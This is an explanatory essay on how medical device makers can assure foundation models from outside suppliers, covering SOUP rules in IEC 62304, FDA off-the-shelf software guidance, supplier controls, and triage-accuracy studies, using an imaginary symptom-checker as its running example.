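# Process assurance and product assurance for foundation models built into other companies' products

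## Two ways to trust a component someone else built

Process assurance and product assurance are two grounds for trusting a component that someone else made. Process assurance is based on how the maker developed the component, including the records, methods, controls and audits involved. Product assurance is based on examining the component itself through tests, analysis, trials and monitoring in use. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long relied on both, and the balance depends on what they can learn by inspecting the finished part.

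The distinction now matters to companies that put artificial intelligence into their products. A maker of medical software, for example, usually uses a large language model trained by another company, and then has to show that the whole product is safe. The company that trained the model is the supplier, and the company that builds it into a product and is responsible for that product is the integrator.

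Regulators are still working out what to ask of integrators. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the agency's position as being that the device maker must evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model inside it. The discussion paper does not set policy. The agency also asked how device makers might detect and respond to a supplier's changes to the model.

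### Wiring harnesses and sterile syringes

Product assurance means checking the finished component itself. For example, a technician can test every connection in a finished wiring harness, the bundle of cables and connectors inside a machine, with a meter and find a break regardless of who built the harness or how carelessly.

Sterilisation is different because testing a sealed syringe for sterility means opening it, which makes it unusable. So the manufacturer first shows that a given treatment reliably kills microbes on that product, then keeps records showing that each batch stayed within the limits for time, temperature, pressure and humidity. Trust in any one syringe comes mostly from those records, which is process assurance. This still involves some testing, since manufacturers measure how many microbes the product carries before treatment and test biological indicators to confirm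 that the treatment works.

Both examples appear in GHTF's *Quality Management Systems* (2004), guidance from a group of medical device regulators and manufacturers. It includes a short procedure for deciding whether to validate a process. The manufacturer first asks whether later measurement can verify the output. If it can, the manufacturer asks whether that check is enough to remove unacceptable risk at a reasonable cost. If both answers are yes, the manufacturer can rely on checking the output, provided it also keeps the process under control. Otherwise, it must validate the process or redesign the product so that a simple check is enough.

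Many device makers send their products to an outside steriliser, which puts them in much the same position as an integrator. FDA's *Sterilization Process Controls*, a guide for the agency's inspectors, leaves responsibility for sterility with the device maker. The device maker must be able to produce the validation and processing documents. It must also have checked the contractor's software and staff, for instance by auditing the contractor, visiting it or reviewing its paperwork. An integrator has the same responsibility for its product, but it can usually examine only the model's outputs and whatever the supplier chooses to publish.

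Software engineers have argued for years over process evidence and product evidence. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) criticized the US Department of Defense's system safety standard for failing to distinguish the two clearly, and argued for statistical testing of the finished code. This argument is harder to settle for foundation models because of how suppliers build them and how integrators receive them.

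### What a foundation model is, and how it reaches an integrator

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) defines a foundation model as "a large pretrained model adaptable to many downstream tasks". It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Suppliers make one in roughly five stages.

1. Data collection: the supplier gathers text, code and often images, then filters them and removes duplicates.
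2. Pretraining: a training program adjusts the weights, over an enormous number of examples, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one).
3. Post-training: the supplier trains the model further on example conversations, on ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable results. This stage turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.
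4. Evaluation: the supplier runs the model through tests of ability and safety, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
5. Release: the supplier decides who may use the model and on what terms, writes its documentation, and in most cases goes on to issue new versions.

A fault that matters to one integrator could enter at any of these stages. The data might contain few accounts of an illness's early phase. Raters might have preferred reassuring answers to alarming ones. The evaluation might have included no medical emergencies. An integrator looking only at outputs would have to infer these process faults from their effects.

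The model then reaches the integrator in one of two ways. Some suppliers let anyone download the weights, and the integrator runs the model on machines it controls. Others keep the weights and sell access over the internet, so the integrator's product sends text to the supplier's computers and gets text back.

| | Downloadable weights | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| What the integrator can see | Outputs, the probability of every possible next token, the weights and all the internal calculations | Outputs, sometimes a few token probabilities, and the supplier's documentation |
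| What the integrator can change | The weights (by further training), the sampling settings, the software and hardware that run the model, and everything around it | Its own instructions to the model, the documents it supplies, the settings the supplier exposes, and its own filters; sometimes further training through the supplier's tools |
| Who controls the version | The integrator, which can keep one copy indefinitely | The supplier, which may offer fixed versions for a time |
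| What usually stays out of sight | Training data and development records, unless the supplier publishes them | The same, plus the weights, the serving software and any filters the supplier applies |

The first difference an integrator is likely to notice is control over the version. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may replace a model without notice while keeping its name. The integrator's earlier tests may then describe a model that is no longer running. The supplier's choices also affect the product's behaviour. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's summary of the FDA paper, lists refusals, content policies and output formatting among the things a third party's model may influence.

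Downloading a model's weights strengthens product assurance because it gives the integrator far more to examine. It does not help with process assurance, since the weights contain no readable record of how the supplier produced them. The MHRA, Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, warned in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that the development documents device standards call for may not exist for a large language model, or that the device maker may not have them. It added that many open-source models would probably count as software of unknown provenance, the medical device industry's term for a ready-made component without adequate development records.

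### Why software fails differently from a pump

A pump can fail because a bearing wears out. If a thousand identical pumps run for a year, counting the failures gives a failure rate that applies fairly well to the next thousand. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, calls such events random hardware failures. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, quotes the standard as defining them as failures that occur at a random time and result from degradation of the hardware.

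Software does not wear out, and the standard classes its failures as systematic. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines this as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation can eliminate. If a conventional program gives the wrong answer to one input in one state, it will give the same wrong answer whenever that input and state recur, so running it a thousand times under those conditions reveals no more than running it once. A second copy of the program fails alongside the first, so it does not provide the protection that a spare pump provides against a worn bearing.

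For this reason, Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to borrowing hardware methods for AI. Khlaaf argues that techniques that start from the measured failure rates of parts will not uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures.

It would be a mistake to conclude that probability has no place here. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* takes up that inference and rejects it: the program may always fail on a certain input, but the arrival of that input can still be a matter of chance. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out the arithmetic. In simplified notation, the probability of failure on the next use is

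p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, P(x) is the probability that a user presents input x, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on it and 0 if it does not. The program fixes F. The users fix P. Suppose a fault shows itself only when someone describes an asthma attack in a particular way. If one message in 500 fits that description, p is 1 in 500. At a clinic for lung disease it might be 1 in 20, with not a line of code altered. A failure rate for software therefore belongs to the software together with a population of users, and an integrator cannot simply adopt the figure that a supplier measured on different users.

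### What sampling changes

Most language models add a further source of chance. Hydari and Iqbal explain that at each step the model computes a score for each of the tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and typically draws one token using a pseudo-random number generator. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that after the words "You should" the model gives "go" a probability of 0.9 and "rest" a probability of 0.1. On average, one reply in ten will continue with "rest", and the advice after that word may differ too.

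In the formula, F(x) is now the probability that the model fails on input x, so it can take any value from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 or 1. This means tests can easily miss a failure. If a model mishandles a particular emergency once in twenty attempts, a tester who tries the case once will see a correct answer 95% of the time. Even ten independent attempts will all be correct about 60% of the time.

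Switching off random sampling may not make a model's output repeatable. In principle, a run is fully repeatable if the weights, the input text, the sampling procedure, the state of the random number generator and the numerical environment all stay fixed. An integrator with its own copy of the weights can get close to that, but one using a hosted service generally cannot. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes that repeated calls may return different results even on settings meant to prevent this, partly because the supplier's computers process many customers' requests together and the size of the batch can alter the rounding of the arithmetic. Zhao adds that, sampling aside, earlier turns in a conversation affect later failures, so test results may not be independent, and a change of version can make old results less relevant.

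Even repeatable answers can be unsafe. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) gave Japanese descriptions of symptoms to gpt-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, first with high sampling randomness and then with almost none. For urgent cases, reducing the randomness raised agreement between repeated runs from about 0.45 to above 0.9. The model's main recommendation was still too weak in at least 99.7% of urgent answers under every setting. For a sudden severe headache that worsened with movement, its usual advice was self-care. These rates should not be applied to current models, but the results show that removing random variation can leave a systematic fault, in the old sense, in place and make it more consistent.

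*Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) draws the general conclusion that assurances about generative AI's results can only be probabilistic. Reliability engineers were already used to probabilistic assurances, but the conclusion will disappoint anyone who hoped to prove from a specification that the component is correct.

### A triage tool as the running example

The following sections use one imaginary product as an example. A small device maker sells a chat tool for patients. A patient types in symptoms, and the tool recommends going to an emergency department now, seeing a doctor within a day or two, booking a routine appointment, or managing at home. The device maker wrote the instructions, the screens and a few fixed rules. The judgement about urgency comes from a supplier's hosted model, whose weights and training data the device maker has never seen.

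The worst hazard is a missed emergency, such as telling someone whose airways are closing that they can wait until tomorrow. Researchers call this emergency under-triage. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) explain in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it is worse than over-triage because it can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, while over-triage mainly adds to the use of health services.

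In one test, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses. That figure is less solid than it looks, because the 64 responses came from variations on four written cases, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned a single asthma scenario. In a supplementary test, the tool missed none of the textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) then tested six other models on the same four cases. They under-triaged 17% of the time when they had to answer in the original exam format and 50% of the time when they answered in free text. All the free-text answers scored as errors still recommended same-day care.

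Other tests have had better results. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini sent all five emergency cases to an emergency department, while the British health service's online symptom checker missed one. The hazard is real, but results vary too much between tests to give a single rate for it. The device maker also can't rely on a model's stated confidence to reveal its mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 emergencies they missed.

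People disagree about what this device maker should have to show before patients use the tool. Some would judge only the finished product, regardless of how the supplier made the model. Others would have the device maker verify how the supplier built the model, arguing that no set of tests can cover everything patients might type. A stricter approach would require both kinds of evidence and restrict what the model may do wherever one is missing.

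The disagreement is about whether testing outputs can find the faults that matter, whether a well-run development process yields a safe model, and whether an integrator, particularly a small one, can obtain and check evidence about that process.

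## How medical device makers handle software of unknown provenance

Medical device makers had to manage software written by others long before foundation models existed. A bedside monitor may run on a commercial operating system, store its readings in a purchased database and draw its graphs with a free library, but the company that sells the monitor is responsible for all of it. The industry's main international software standard, IEC 62304, allows such components as long as the device maker specifies, tests and monitors them. The FDA has traditionally also wanted information about the components' developers.

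### From uncertain pedigree to unknown provenance

Safety engineers were using the acronym SOUP by 2001. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, had commissioned the consultancy Adelard to research how safety-related systems could use existing software components and still comply with IEC 61508. In the two resulting reports, SOUP stood for "software of uncertain pedigree". *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome's own summary of one of the reports, applied the term to graphics libraries, compilers, operating systems, database engines and even complete industrial controllers.

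They did not think an uncertain pedigree was a reason to reject a component. Widely used software can become very reliable, because users report faults and developers fix them, and they gave a formula for the worst case. Suppose a program has N faults at release, and each fault causes d failures before someone fixes it. After t years of use, added up over all copies, the mean time to failure is at least

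e × t / (N × d)

where e is about 2.718. With ten faults, each fixed after a single failure, 1,000 years of accumulated use gives a worst-case mean of about 272 years between failures. An upgrade with new functions undoes much of this. If the upgrade brings five new faults and has accumulated only ten years of use, the worst-case figure falls below 5.5 years, however well the old version behaved. Bishop and colleagues concluded that a continuously changing SOUP product shows no overall growth in reliability and may even get worse.

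That makes it harder to rely on a foundation model's popularity, since suppliers replace their models often. It is also unclear what N would be for a model whose behaviour comes from training, because developers cannot simply find and correct a faulty line of code.

Even for ordinary software, Bishop and colleagues thought it was harder to show that a component was reliable than to find one that was. Software of unknown provenance (SOUP) usually arrives as a black box with little design documentation, and often has extra functions that could interfere with the application. They recommended compiling an "evidence profile" for each component, containing test results, analysis of both the product and the process behind it, experience from earlier uses, and possibly certificates from outside assessors. Testing and field experience would often be enough, but the evidence had to become more rigorous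 as more depended on the component, and source code analysis might become essential.

Device makers could also limit the damage from a faulty component. Bishop and colleagues suggested isolating SOUP from the rest of the system, wrapping it so that the application could use only some of its features, checking its results for plausibility and adding independent safety interlocks. A designer who did none of this would need evidence that the component's probability of failure was acceptably low.

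Their worked example, DUST-EXPERT, was a program that advised industrial users on safety measures for explosive dusts. Its developers had to show that the probability of a dangerous result was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 per consultation. The program ran on Microsoft Windows and used a commercial version of Prolog, a programming language suited to logical rules. The evidence for these components was mainly their large user base and their suppliers' track records. The developers then ran their own acceptance tests, analysed the code and used statistical tests to check the 1-in-1,000 target.

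One large difference is that the DUST-EXPERT developers wrote the safety rules themselves from a formal specification, and the SOUP only ran or displayed them. In the triage tool, the SOUP supplies the medical judgement, and the device maker has no complete specification of good triage to check that judgement against.

### The two halves of the definition

The International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 62304, *Medical device software*, in 2006, five years after the Adelard reports. It kept the acronym SOUP but used it to mean "software of unknown provenance". The standard is mostly about process. It sets out the tasks a device maker must carry out when developing and maintaining software, and leaves validation and final release of the device to other standards. SOUP is an exception to this approach, because the usual obligations for design and implementation do not apply to it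 (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems*, 2021).

The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, quotes the full definition of software of unknown provenance (SOUP). A component is SOUP if it is "already developed and generally available" and was not developed for use in the medical device, or if it was previously developed and "adequate records of the development processes are not available". *When is cots not soup*, a presentation by the operating system maker QNX, includes the same definition.

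Only the second half of the definition concerns records. A commercial operating system with complete development records is still SOUP, because it is on general sale and was not made for the device. A module that a device maker's own staff wrote ten years ago might be SOUP only because its development records are missing.

A general-purpose foundation model meets the first half of the definition, and is therefore SOUP, even if its supplier publishes every document from the training run. A model that a contractor trained specially for one device would be SOUP only if its development records were inadequate. So an integrator cannot avoid the SOUP rules by getting better records from a general-purpose supplier. Classifying a model as SOUP also does not oblige anyone to produce records.

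In 2015, the standard's committee was already working on a second edition when it issued an amendment that added requirements for legacy software and revised how device makers assign safety classes. Europe adopted the amendment as CENELEC's *Medical device software* (2015). According to LIMSWiki's online reference page *IEC 62304*, a review confirmed the standard in 2023, so the second edition had not replaced it by then. The duties described here come from the 2006 text as amended in 2015, which is also the version engineers have used when trying to apply the SOUP rules to AI models.

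### What the standard requires for SOUP

Suppose the maker of the triage tool treats its hosted model as SOUP. Stirbu and colleagues list the clauses that then apply.

The device maker first plans how to integrate the model into the product and test the combination (clause 5.1.5). It would have to decide, for instance, what the tool does when the supplier's service doesn't respond, or when the model returns three paragraphs of advice but the screen is designed to show one of four urgency levels. The device maker also plans its risk management (clause 5.1.7), where the main risk is a missed emergency.

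Clause 5.3.3 requires the device maker to state what the component must do and how well. This is routine for a library that converts temperatures but much harder for a model that judges urgency. No finite set of tests could show that the model meets a requirement to recommend the emergency department in every emergency, so the device maker would probably have to specify a maximum rate of missed emergencies for a stated population of patients. Clause 5.3.4 covers the hardware and software that the component needs in order to run. If the model is hosted, the supplier chooses most of this hardware and software, and the device maker never sees it.

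Under clause 7.1.3, once the device maker has chosen a component, it must keep evaluating the anomalies that the component's maintainer publishes. If a database supplier reports that one version loses records under heavy load, the device maker works out whether its own product could produce that load and what would happen to a patient if it did. The device maker has to evaluate only the defects that the supplier publishes, so it has nothing to evaluate if the supplier keeps no anomaly list. None of the SOUP clauses requires a supplier to keep one.

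Clauses 7.4.1 and 7.4.2 require the device maker to consider whether a change to the component creates a new way for someone to come to harm or weakens an existing safeguard. Suppose the triage tool displays a red warning when a filter finds the words "call an ambulance" in the model's output. If a new version of the model produced "get emergency help" instead, the warning would stop appearing even though the advice was just as good. The device maker can analyse a change only if it knows the change happened, and it may not know when a hosted model has changed.

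Under clause 8.1.2, the device maker must also keep a register of the SOUP in its product. The register is useful only if each entry identifies a specific version, and the name of a hosted model might not do that.

None of these clauses requires the device maker to audit the supplier, visit it, interview its engineers or read its development records. Stirbu and colleagues say that device makers "quite often" go further than the clauses and assess how mature the developer's engineering practices are, as well as checking for security threats and licence restrictions. They also warn that meeting these few clauses can take considerable resources. For SOUP, IEC 62304 therefore relies on product assurance, combined with a disciplined process on the device maker's own side.

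### The FDA and the audit of the developer

The FDA uses the term off-the-shelf (OTS) software, which it defines as a generally available component whose life cycle the device maker cannot claim to control completely. The term overlaps with SOUP, though according to the Johner Institute some components are only SOUP and others are only OTS. An old in-house module with missing paperwork, for example, would be SOUP but not OTS, because it was never generally available.

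FDA (1999) asked for more information about developers than IEC 62304 later required. Its guidance ranked software by the worst harm a failure could cause. The agency reasoned that software failures are systematic, so device makers cannot use traditional statistical methods to estimate their probability and should concentrate on severity instead. The highest rank, "major level of concern", covered software whose failure could lead to death or serious injury, including through incorrect or delayed information. For diagnostic tests, the agency counted a result that delayed important treatment as an injury. The triage tool would have belonged in the highest rank.

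Every device with off-the-shelf (OTS) software needed basic documentation, including the exact version, the reasons for choosing it and the test results. The FDA also asked whether a current list of known bugs existed. If a major concern remained after the device maker added safeguards, the FDA expected an audit of the software's developer. If an audit was not possible and the concern was still major, the agency advised that the software "may not be appropriate" for the device.

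Under the FDA's 1999 guidance, the evidence a bought-in software component needs depends on its use, and one of the examples is a neural network. The FDA wrote that a commercially available network used for pattern recognition would need extensive validation in a Pap smear screening device, which looks for abnormal cells in samples from the cervix, or for analysing ECGs, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The same network might need less rigorous documentation for less critical analysis of EEGs, the equivalent recordings from the brain. For knowledge-based software in general, including neural networks, the agency wanted tests to cover the indirect effects of a recommendation, such as a patient missing the right diagnostic test or treatment.

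FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) keeps much of this framework but changes what the agency asks about the developer.

| | 1999 guidance | 2023 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Products for which the FDA asks about the developer's methods | Those where a software failure could still cause death or serious injury after safeguards | Those where a software failure carries a probable risk of death or serious injury, judged before safeguards |
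| What the device maker should provide | An audit of the developer | Assurance that the developer's methods are appropriate and sufficient, for example through a review of them |
| When the software may be unsuitable | No audit is possible, and the level of concern is still major after safeguards | No assurance is possible, and the residual risk is unacceptable under the device maker's risk management plan |
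| Products with lower risks | Basic documentation and, at a moderate level of concern, a justification of the residual risk | The device maker keeps the information about the developer in its own design file, and the FDA may ask for more |

The move from an audit to assurance gives the device maker more freedom, because a review is now one example of how to provide that assurance. The review FDA describes would still be demanding, since it thoroughly assesses the developer's documents on how it built and qualified the software. A supplier's marketing material or a short summary of its safety tests would not obviously meet that description.

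In both versions, the software becomes doubtful only if the device maker cannot get the evidence about the developer and has not dealt with the risk through its safeguards. In 1999, the FDA's condition for the remaining risk depended on how badly a failure could hurt someone. The important change in 2023 was to make it depend on whether the residual risk is acceptable "as defined in the risk management plan", which the device maker writes.

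The difference could decide whether the triage tool can use a model whose supplier won't disclose how it was trained. Under the 1999 guidance, the model might be unsuitable if a missed emergency could still kill someone after the device maker added filters and warnings. Under the 2023 guidance, the device maker could set a limit in its plan, perhaps that the tool must miss no more emergencies than nurses on a telephone helpline do. If trials showed that the tool met the limit, the device maker could argue for using the model with no assurance about its development. FDA reviewers would see the plan and might reject the limit. Still, under the 2023 guidance, strong product assurance can make up for missing process assurance, even when a product's failure could kill someone.

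The 2023 guidance is broader on one point, because the FDA now judges the risk before the device maker applies any safeguards. Adding a filter to the triage tool would therefore not remove the question about the supplier's methods. Neither document is binding, and a device maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

Other parts of the 2023 guidance fit a downloaded model better than a hosted one. The FDA wants the device maker to test with the exact version it will use and to validate the device for every version it allows. Ideally, the device would check its software at start-up and shut down safely if it found the wrong version. An integrator that runs its own copy of a model's weights could do this easily, but one using a hosted service can check only the version name that the supplier reports. The device maker should also have arrangements for when the developer changes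 the software or stops supporting it. The agency warns that a component on sale today may not exist in two years.

The FDA accepts that black-box tests may support some claims about an off-the-shelf component, but it considers it important to retest the full system after a change because the component's logic paths are unknown. Suppliers that don't want to share their development records with customers can submit them confidentially to the FDA in a device master file.

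### Supplier controls under ISO 13485

Quality management rules also set a device maker's duties towards its suppliers. Earlier US regulations required procedures to ensure that anything "purchased or otherwise received" met specified requirements, wording broad enough to include model weights that a company downloads for free. In 2022 the FDA proposed replacing most of its quality rules with ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality management systems, and judged the two sets of requirements substantially similar. ISO 13485 has been part of the US rules since February 2026.

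ISO 13485 requires a device maker to set criteria for choosing suppliers, evaluate them against those criteria, monitor their performance and verify what it buys. The effort should be in proportion to the risk, so the supplier of the triage model would need far more attention than the supplier of the tool's fonts. An audit is a common way to evaluate a supplier, but the standard does not require one. Where applicable, the device maker also needs the supplier's written agreement to give notice before any change that could affect whether the component meets the purchasing requirements.

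An agreement like that would greatly reduce the problem of silent updates to hosted models if the supplier signed it. But the supplier of a general-purpose model may have millions of customers on standard terms and little reason to negotiate with a small device maker.

### Applying the rules to foundation models

Stirbu and colleagues argued in 2021 that a third-party machine learning model counts as SOUP whether the device maker builds it in as a library, calls it as a service or loads it as data at runtime. On that view, both downloaded weights and hosted models qualify. The 2015 amendment to IEC 62304 offers some support, at least for downloaded weights. CENELEC includes software that another program executes and does not distinguish between software delivered on a disk and over a network.

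In a 2023 post, the British regulator, the MHRA, applied the label "software of unknown provenance" only to open-source language models, and only where another company adapts one or uses it as a component of a medical device. A general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. Once a company directs the model towards a medical purpose, the product probably is a medical device, and the MHRA said that difficulty in complying would not exempt it from regulation.

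The SOUP clauses do not require the development documents whose absence worried the MHRA, so a device maker could follow every clause and still know very little about why the model behaves as it does. The MHRA said it was "open-minded about how best to assure LLMs", but it required evidence that any device is safe and performs as intended under normal conditions of use.

People in the industry do not agree on the label either. For *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development*, St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues quizzed 44 people at a medical device cybersecurity conference in Boston in October 2025 about pre-trained models, which they take to include both large language models and smaller image-recognition networks. About 30% said they used such models in developing their products, and another 9% did not know. Asked how to classify a pre-trained model,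 34% chose SOUP, 43% chose "AI component" and 14% chose "integrated software item".

St John Lynch and colleagues take the answers as evidence of confusion, though they call the quiz only an early indicator. The sample was small and came from a single event, and the answers overlap because a model can be both an AI component and SOUP. Someone who chose "AI component" might still follow every SOUP procedure. The safer conclusion is that "SOUP" is not the first term most of the respondents associate with a pre-trained model.

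The more important disagreement is whether the SOUP duties are enough. Stirbu and colleagues wanted to use the existing procedures, but added that the model's developer should supply documentation on at least the input data, the algorithm's design and the decisions it outputs, in enough detail for the device maker to reduce the risks from each. They also thought that checking whether a monitoring system suits a model might require access to the training data. So even supporters of the SOUP approach wanted some evidence of how the developer made the model.

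St John Lynch and colleagues go further and call pre-trained models "a special kind of SOUP". They complain that current standards require no more control over a model than over an ordinary programming interface or development tool. One of their examples is TELL 2.0, which looks for signs of cognitive decline in how people speak and write. Its developers built it on an existing language model and trained it on Spanish. St John Lynch and colleagues worry that it could misread slang, accents or specialist terms, and that a related English-language product could inherit further problems, though they do not report that either has happened. The example illustrates their concern that an upstream developer's choice for one population can affect patients in another.

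They propose a long checklist for device makers. Much of it covers how much documentation the supplier provides about the source and quality of the training data, how annotators labelled it, the training settings, and the model's performance on its original task, repeatability and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. An integrator could test some of these itself, such as repeatability, but could not find out from outputs alone how the annotators worked.

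China's medical products regulator, the NMPA, has issued YY/T 1833.5-2024, a standard that sets quality requirements for pre-trained models in AI medical devices. St John Lynch and colleagues compared their checklist with the standard and write that Europe and the United States have nothing equivalent. The checklist mixes the Chinese requirements with their own, so it is only a rough guide to the standard. Many of the checklist's entries are for the model's provider, who should declare how robust the model is and how well it generalises, give written evidence, and submit the model and its documentation for evaluation.

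If those entries reflect the Chinese text, the standard, unlike IEC 62304 and the FDA's guidance, expects the supplier to take part. However, the "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, and a supplier with no interest in the Chinese device market could ignore it.

St John Lynch and colleagues report that in the United States, the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, asked the FDA to make clear that its quality system requirements should not apply to outside developers of foundation models. The association favoured a risk-based approach. Suppliers can also disclaim medical use. Microsoft, for example, warns that its healthcare foundation models are for research and development and that it did not design them for clinical use as they stand.

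St John Lynch and colleagues argue that where a supplier provides too little information, the device maker should assume the worst about the model and verify and validate the product accordingly. They do not explain how a device maker would work out the worst case for a language model whose training it knows nothing about.

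## Where the SOUP approach has broken down

The SOUP clauses of IEC 62304 protect patients only if the device maker knows that a SOUP component is in its product, can state what the component must do, hears about its defects, keeps it at a known version, and stops its faults from reaching a patient. The standard does not present these five conditions as assumptions, but each clause depends on at least one of them.

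Device makers have already seen most of these assumptions fail, or come close to failing, with ordinary software. Some of these failures would have happened even if everyone had followed the rules, while others happened because somebody ignored an instruction and would have been prevented by better discipline.

### Knowing that the component is there

In 2019 the FDA warned device makers about URGENT/11, a group of security flaws in IPnet, software that computers use to communicate over a network. An attacker could use the flaws to take control of a medical device, change what it did or stop it working. The attack might go unnoticed because the device could treat it as normal network traffic.

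A device maker could have IPnet in its product without having chosen it. The FDA named six operating systems that contained it, including VxWorks and ThreadX, and warned that other applications and equipment might contain it too. IPnet's original vendor may have stopped supporting it, but some manufacturers held licences that let them keep using it without support. By the time of the warning, device makers had found the flaws in an imaging system, an infusion pump and an anaesthesia machine. The FDA expected to hear of more affected devices, though it had received no reports of patient harm.

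A device maker could have followed the rules, listing its operating system and exact version in its SOUP register and reading every bulletin from the supplier, and still not have known whether its pump contained IPnet. URGENT/11 was therefore mainly a failure of the rules. The United States has narrowed this gap since 2023 by requiring makers of internet-connected devices to give the FDA a list of their software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

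The maker of the triage tool knows about the main model it pays for, but it may know less about the other products it buys. For example, if it adds a translation service for patients who don't write English, that service may use a language model that the seller doesn't mention. A mistranslated symptom would reach the triage model as if the patient had typed it.

Even a known model can be hard to identify. St John Lynch and colleagues list a sample of medical language models that anyone can download, and two of them are called ClinicalBERT. One developer trained its model on a large body of text about many diseases and then on patient records. Another adapted Google's older BERT model to clinical notes. A register entry containing only the name "ClinicalBERT" would fit both, and would not show that the second model may have inherited faults from BERT.

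Buying model access through an intermediary adds the risk of getting a different model from the one advertised. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of 17 unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, documented undisclosed substitutions, weaker abilities and different safety behaviour. A careful device maker would avoid such a reseller but might not find out that a contractor had used one.

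### Stating what the component must do

Suppose the triage tool uses a bought-in date library to work out a patient's age. The device maker could write this requirement:

> The function takes a date of birth and a current date, both between 1 January 1900 and 31 December 2100, and returns the number of completed years. In non-leap years, someone born on 29 February completes a year on 1 March. The function returns an error if either date is invalid or the date of birth is after the current date.

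Two testers working independently would write down the same expected answer for any pair of dates. That range contains about 5.4 billion pairs, so a computer could check them all.

For the model, the device maker might start with "returns 'emergency department' whenever the patient has an emergency". But the model never sees the patient, only what the patient types, and some people having a heart attack describe indigestion. A second attempt might be "whenever a competent doctor reading the message would suspect an emergency". That is fairer to the model, but doctors disagree about borderline messages. A third attempt could read:

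> When at least two of three emergency doctors judge that an adult user's message calls for emergency care, the model recommends something less urgent no more than 1 time in 200.

This requirement can be tested on a sample, but it covers only a small part of what the model will do. The date library accepts only two dates, whereas the model will respond to almost anything. A patient may ask about a child, mix two languages, or ask whether to double an inhaler dose. The device maker would need further requirements for all of these, including a list of things the model must not do, and there is no obvious way to tell when that list is complete.

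Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, describe the same difficulty under European law. Their hypothetical product helps family doctors decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 for suspected lung cancer. One doctor uploads a chest X-ray and asks the model to report signs of cancer, as the device maker intended. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess. The model answers, and the product now has a use that its maker never assessed, in patients with any kind of lung disease.

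The European Medical Device Regulation expects a device maker to define the intended use first, then estimate the risks, reduce them and monitor what remains. If the definition is incomplete, the maker will misjudge the risks at every later step. Onitiu and colleagues propose that device makers work backwards, from the users, tasks and hazards that a model makes possible to an intended use. They argue from an invented example and did not test a product. The triage tool is also somewhat easier to control than the one in their example, because its maker writes the instructions and the patient supplies only the message. Working backwards would probably produce a longer list of foreseeable uses, but the maker would still have to decide where to end it.

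Some makers of symptom checkers avoid the problem by writing the medical reasoning themselves. St John Lynch and colleagues give the example of Ada Health, whose product uses the company's own medical knowledge base and reasoning algorithms instead of a general-purpose language model. Ada's developers decided what each part should do, so they can state it.

A narrow specification would satisfy IEC 62304. The maker of the triage tool could comply by writing the 1-in-200 requirement and showing that the model meets it, without saying anything about inhaler doses. Following the rule more carefully would not help much, because the weakness is in the rule itself.

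### Hearing about defects

Log4j is a free logging library for Java programs. In December 2021 its maintainers, the Apache Software Foundation, disclosed a flaw that became known as Log4Shell. An attacker who could get a program to log a certain short piece of text could run their own code on the computer. The public record of the flaw, CVE-2021-44228, included the affected versions and the highest possible severity score. When its first fix turned out to be incomplete, Apache published another record and another release.

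The SOUP clauses must have been written for roughly this situation. A device maker that knew it used Log4j could compare version numbers, work out whether an attacker could reach its logs, and install the new release. The hard part for many organisations was finding Log4j inside other companies' products, the same problem as with IPnet. But the flaw had been in the library since 2013, and for eight years nobody could have read about it in an anomaly list.

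It isn't obvious what an entry for a model would contain. Suppose a supplier learns that its model sometimes fails to recognize a worsening asthma attack. When a patient writes that her wheezing has stopped but she is exhausted, the model responds as if she is improving, although the wheezing may have stopped because very little air is moving. A useful entry would have to identify which descriptions cause the mistake, and there may be no clear boundary between those that do and those that don't. Retraining the model could remove this fault but introduce others.

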